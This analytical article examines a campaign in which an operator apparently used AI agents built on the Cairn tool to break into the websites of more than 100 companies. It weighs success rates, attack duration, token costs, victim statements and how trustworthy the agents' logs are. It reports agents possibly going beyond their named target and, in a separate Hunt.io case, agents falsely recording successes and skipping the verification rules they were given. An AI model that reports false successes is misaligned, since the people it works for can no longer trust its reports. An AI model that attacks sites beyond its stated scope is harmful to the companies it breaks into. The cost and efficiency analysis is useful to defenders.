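The detour in the break-in that Reuters describes is harder to classify. The agents may have gone beyond the target the operator had named, but the operator would presumably have been pleased. Neither NorForge nor Reuters reports clear evidence of disobedience, such as agents carrying on after an operator told them to stop.

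## What counts as a break-in, and what the figures show

The figure of more than 100 companies almost certainly comes from projects that the agents marked as finished. Outsiders have confirmed only a few of those, so it matters what each published figure measures.

An attempt begins when agents start work on a site. It becomes a reported success if they record that they have reached their goal. It is confirmed when somebody other than the agents, usually the victim, finds that an intruder got in. Theft means that the intruder also copied data out, which may not happen even in a real break-in. News reports often combine these categories. For example, Zorz gives a single figure of 10 organisations where the attackers gained access or took data in the campaign that Unit 42 studied.

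| What happened | Published figure for this campaign | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | More than 1,100 projects, or more than 1,200 sites | The panels, as NorForge and Reuters read them |
| Success reported by the agents | Sites of more than 100 companies | The agents' own records |
| Confirmed break-in | Four companies acknowledged an incident, and NorForge confirmed some break-ins itself | The companies and NorForge |
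| Theft of data | None established | No public evidence either way |

### Counting the attempts

NorForge's count of 1,100 projects and the Reuters count of 1,200 sites may both be right. The Reuters figure covers the period up to about 16 October, and NorForge may have stopped counting earlier. At about 50 new projects a day, stopping two days earlier would explain the difference of 100.

The number of projects may also differ from the number of sites, because one project may cover several sites. The typical task that Snorre published refers to shops in the plural, though the operator's program may have pasted the same wording into every task. An operator can also start a second project against a site after the first fails, which would push the number of projects above the number of sites. The attackers in Unit 42's study ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and they seem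 to have used a stronger model to retry some targets they had failed to break into.

Successes are counted by company, and each company may own several sites. None of this changes the overall findings much, but it makes precise percentages pointless.

### The success rate

A hundred successes in 1,200 attempts is a success rate of about 8 per cent. NorForge estimated about 10 per cent, according to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026), a news summary of the research. Both figures are rough and come from the panels, so their agreement is not evidence that the agents' reports were true.

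Dozens of projects were probably still running when Reuters took its count, and a few of them would have succeeded later, so one in twelve is slightly too low for the share of attempts the agents reported as successful. The share that were real break-ins could easily be lower than one in twelve, because some of the reports may be false.

Comparisons with other hackers are even less reliable. Radar Digital notes that the groups NorForge observed used different criteria for when an operation was complete. A group that stops once its agents have confirmed a weakness will seem more successful than one that requires lasting access, even if their agents are equally good.

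The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. IT Brew reports on another campaign, in which an attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets, partly by hand, and Unit 42 could confirm only three successes, or about one in 150. By that measure, the hacker in the NorForge case looks more than ten times as successful. But only four companies in the NorForge case have acknowledged an incident, and four in 1,200 is one in 300, a lower rate than in the other campaign. Neither comparison is fair, because the number of confirmed break-ins depends heavily on how many victims somebody contacted and how many answered.

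### How long the attacks took

Reuters reports that a typical success took 23 hours, but Radar Digital's account gives the figure as an average of slightly under 23 hours. In Unit 42's study, single operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. If the attacks on the shops varied as much, the agents may have got into some of them within an hour, and a few very long projects may have raised the average. The figure presumably covers the time from the start of a project to its end, so it may include hours when the agents were waiting.

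A hundred successes at 23 hours each make 2,300 hours. The 21 days from 25 September to 16 October contain 504 hours, so on average between four and five of the projects that eventually succeeded were running at any moment. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year to put in 2,300 hours, though a skilled person might need far fewer hours for each site.

The failed projects add much more, but nobody has published how long they ran. If the other 1,100 averaged six hours each, about 18 projects were running at once. If they lasted as long as the successful ones, about 55 were. These rough figures assume that the operator spread the work evenly over the three weeks.

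### What the campaign cost

Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used roughly $5,000 worth of tokens, or about $50 per success and $4 per attempt. According to Radar Digital, NorForge calculated an average of about $5 per project, including those that failed or that somebody interrupted. At a success rate of 10 per cent, an attacker has to pay for ten projects to get one success, which also comes to $50. Most of that money goes on the nine failures, $45 if every project costs the same.

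NorForge could not see how many tokens the agents had used, and acknowledged considerable uncertainty. The total cost, the cost per success and the cost per attempt all rest on the same estimate, so an error in it affects all three. If the average project cost $10, for example, a success cost $100. The cost also depends on the model, since AI companies charge very different amounts per token, and it is uncertain how much of the work, if any, an Anthropic model did. If half the reported successes were false, each real break-in cost twice the estimated amount.

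The estimate leaves out the servers, the list of shops and the operator's time. At $25 an hour, even 100 hours of preparation would add only $2,500, or $25 per success.

The campaign was therefore probably cheap even if the estimate is badly wrong. The tokens for one success would cost only $250 even at five times NorForge's figure. Nobody knows what the operator earned from the access, if anything, so it is unclear whether the campaign was profitable.

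### What the companies said

Deere told Reuters that it had "no indication" of access to sensitive information and had taken "necessary remediation actions." SharkNinja said the threat to its product support site was contained, according to Claims Journal.

A company has reasons to play down a break-in, and Deere worded its answer carefully. The wording may mean that investigators looked thoroughly and found nothing, or that they had little evidence to examine. Deere confirmed that something happened, but not the agents' account of how they got in or what they could reach.

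As SharkNinja's answer illustrates, an intruder who controls a big company's product support site may still be far from customer accounts or the internal network. An outside vendor runs the Cummins website, so the server may not belong to Cummins. It is therefore more accurate to say that the agents reported breaking into websites of more than 100 companies than that they hacked the companies themselves. The difference may hardly matter for a small online shop, because the website is most of the business and customers type their card details into it.

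Whether the intruders also took data is unknown. An operator who wanted lasting access might well leave the data alone at first to avoid drawing attention, and take it later. A company with an intruder still on its server could therefore lose data later, even if no theft was known in October.

### How far to trust the panels

Agents can record a success that never happened. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, describes a clear example from a different campaign. The attacker in that campaign used other software, which divided the work among specialised AI agents. Agents kept receiving assignments that assumed an earlier, unsupported claim of success was true, even though more than 27 follow-up tests failed.

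The attacker had tried to prevent this by instructing the agents to reproduce a result and collect evidence of its effect before accepting it. The agents either didn't follow the rule or followed it badly. The hacker in the NorForge case gave instructions of fewer than 100 characters, which left little room for rules about checking.

In Hunt.io's case, later failures exposed the mistake, at least to the researchers. A false claim at the end of a Cairn project may be harder to notice, because the project stops once the model marks the goal as met, so no later agent fails while trying to build on the result.

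Hunt.io also confirmed real break-ins in the same campaign, including one at a district government and one at a university. Its example is a good reason to expect some false reports among the hundred or so in the NorForge case, but not a basis for estimating how many.

The passwords and other secrets left in the panels allow a limited check. Radar Digital reports that NorForge found hundreds of them and that an automated tool classified 11 per cent as valid. The rest may have been out of date, invented by the agents or impossible for the tool to test. Some of the valid ones belonged to the attackers, so they aren't evidence of a break-in. Snorre found one task that gave full access to the place where an attacker was collecting data. The 11 per cent also appears to cover all the malicious panels, so it can't be used to estimate how many of this operator's successes were real.

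Open panels also reveal only careless operators. Most of the control pages Snorre found for Cairn and similar software required authorisation, so he could not see the activity behind them. More careful hackers may supervise their agents better and succeed more often, or they may attack better-defended targets and succeed less often. One in twelve is a rough success rate for one operator with one kind of target, so it shouldn't be treated as the rate for AI agents in general.

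The count may be too low even for this operator, who could have had other panels that were locked, or could have deleted some projects, as the operator in Gambit's report did. It could also be too high, because NorForge describes the 14 panels as "likely associated" with the group, so some may have belonged to someone else.

The victims' replies to Reuters are the best evidence against these doubts. Four companies acknowledged an incident, a fifth was investigating, and Reuters reports no denials. Those replies would have been very unlikely if the panels had been a hoax or the agents had invented nearly all their successes.

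The four companies' answers are hard to explain if the agents' reports were mostly wrong, even though the companies were not a random sample. If they had been, and half the reported successes were false, the chance that all four had really suffered a break-in would be one in sixteen. If nine in ten were false, it would be one in 10,000. This calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because a company that already knew about an intruder may have been readier to answer, and one that had found nothing may have ignored the message or still been looking.

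NorForge's own checks, such as the one that found a backdoor at the hardware supplier, support the same conclusion. They are better evidence than an agent's report because they come from the sites themselves. Radar Digital does not say how many sites NorForge checked or how its researchers chose them, so the checks can't be used to calculate an error rate either.

The number of real break-ins is probably somewhat lower than the number reported, unless locked panels or deleted projects make up the difference. But even if a third of the reports were false, the agents would still have broken into the websites of nearly 70 companies in three weeks.
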